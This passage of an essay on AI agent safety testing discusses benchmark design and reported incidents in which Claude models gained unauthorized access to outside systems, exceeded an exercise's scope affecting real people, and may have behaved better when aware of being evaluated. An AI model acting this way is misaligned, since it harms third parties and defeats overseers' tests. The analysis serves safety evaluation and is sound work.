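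The trained model may therefore have learned to recognize hostile users instead of harmful outcomes, which is the confusion that VERA's verifiers are meant to avoid. Feng and colleagues could check this by testing the model on runs in which the agent resisted an attack. If it judges outcomes, it should label those runs safe. They should also keep all versions of a scenario together in either the training data or the test data, but they don't say whether they did.

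### Do sandbox results carry over?

Of the 40 benchmarks that Li and colleagues surveyed, 34 use sandboxed settings and only one uses live systems. None has had its results validated against incidents in deployment. These benchmarks can't show whether an agent would behave better or worse outside the sandbox.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cybersecurity tests in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems. The same evaluation partner built all four tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. As is standard in these tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of Anthropic's released products.

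The false instruction doesn't fully excuse the models, because they came across evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic found that they discounted this evidence and pursued their tasks recklessly, and it judged the behaviour to be misaligned. It found no attempt to conceal anything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames a failure of operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions for a narrow task.

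A deployed agent has no instruction telling it that nothing is real, but the incidents are some evidence against assuming that sandbox tests therefore exaggerate the danger. An agent that explains away signs of a real system during a test might also do so at work, and mistake a real database for a practice copy. But all four models had received the false instruction, so the incidents don't show how often an agent would make this mistake without it.

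Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations.

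That is 21% of runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%. Unlike the four accidental cases, this one has a clear denominator, but it covers only one model on one hacking challenge with its safeguards off, so it isn't an estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. This matters for every test described so far, because safety gains from training should at least partly carry over to deployment, while a clean result from a model that behaved well because it recognized the test is weak evidence of what it would do elsewhere. Testers could try to separate the two explanations by varying how much the same task looks like a test.

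The four accidental cases were also hard to find. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while collecting material for METR, it noticed another set of transcripts with internet access, which contained the fourth incident, from January 2026. The first search had missed this incident because it started from an incomplete list of the tests that could reach the internet. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

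A verifier that checks only the sandbox's own mail server and databases would probably have missed this kind of harm, because it happened on other people's computers. Feng and colleagues give parallel VERA runs separate networks, but they don't say whether the containers can reach the internet. VERA's search service, SearXNG, normally forwards queries to outside search engines. Testers should therefore block outgoing connections by default, log every attempt, and check before each run that the block works.
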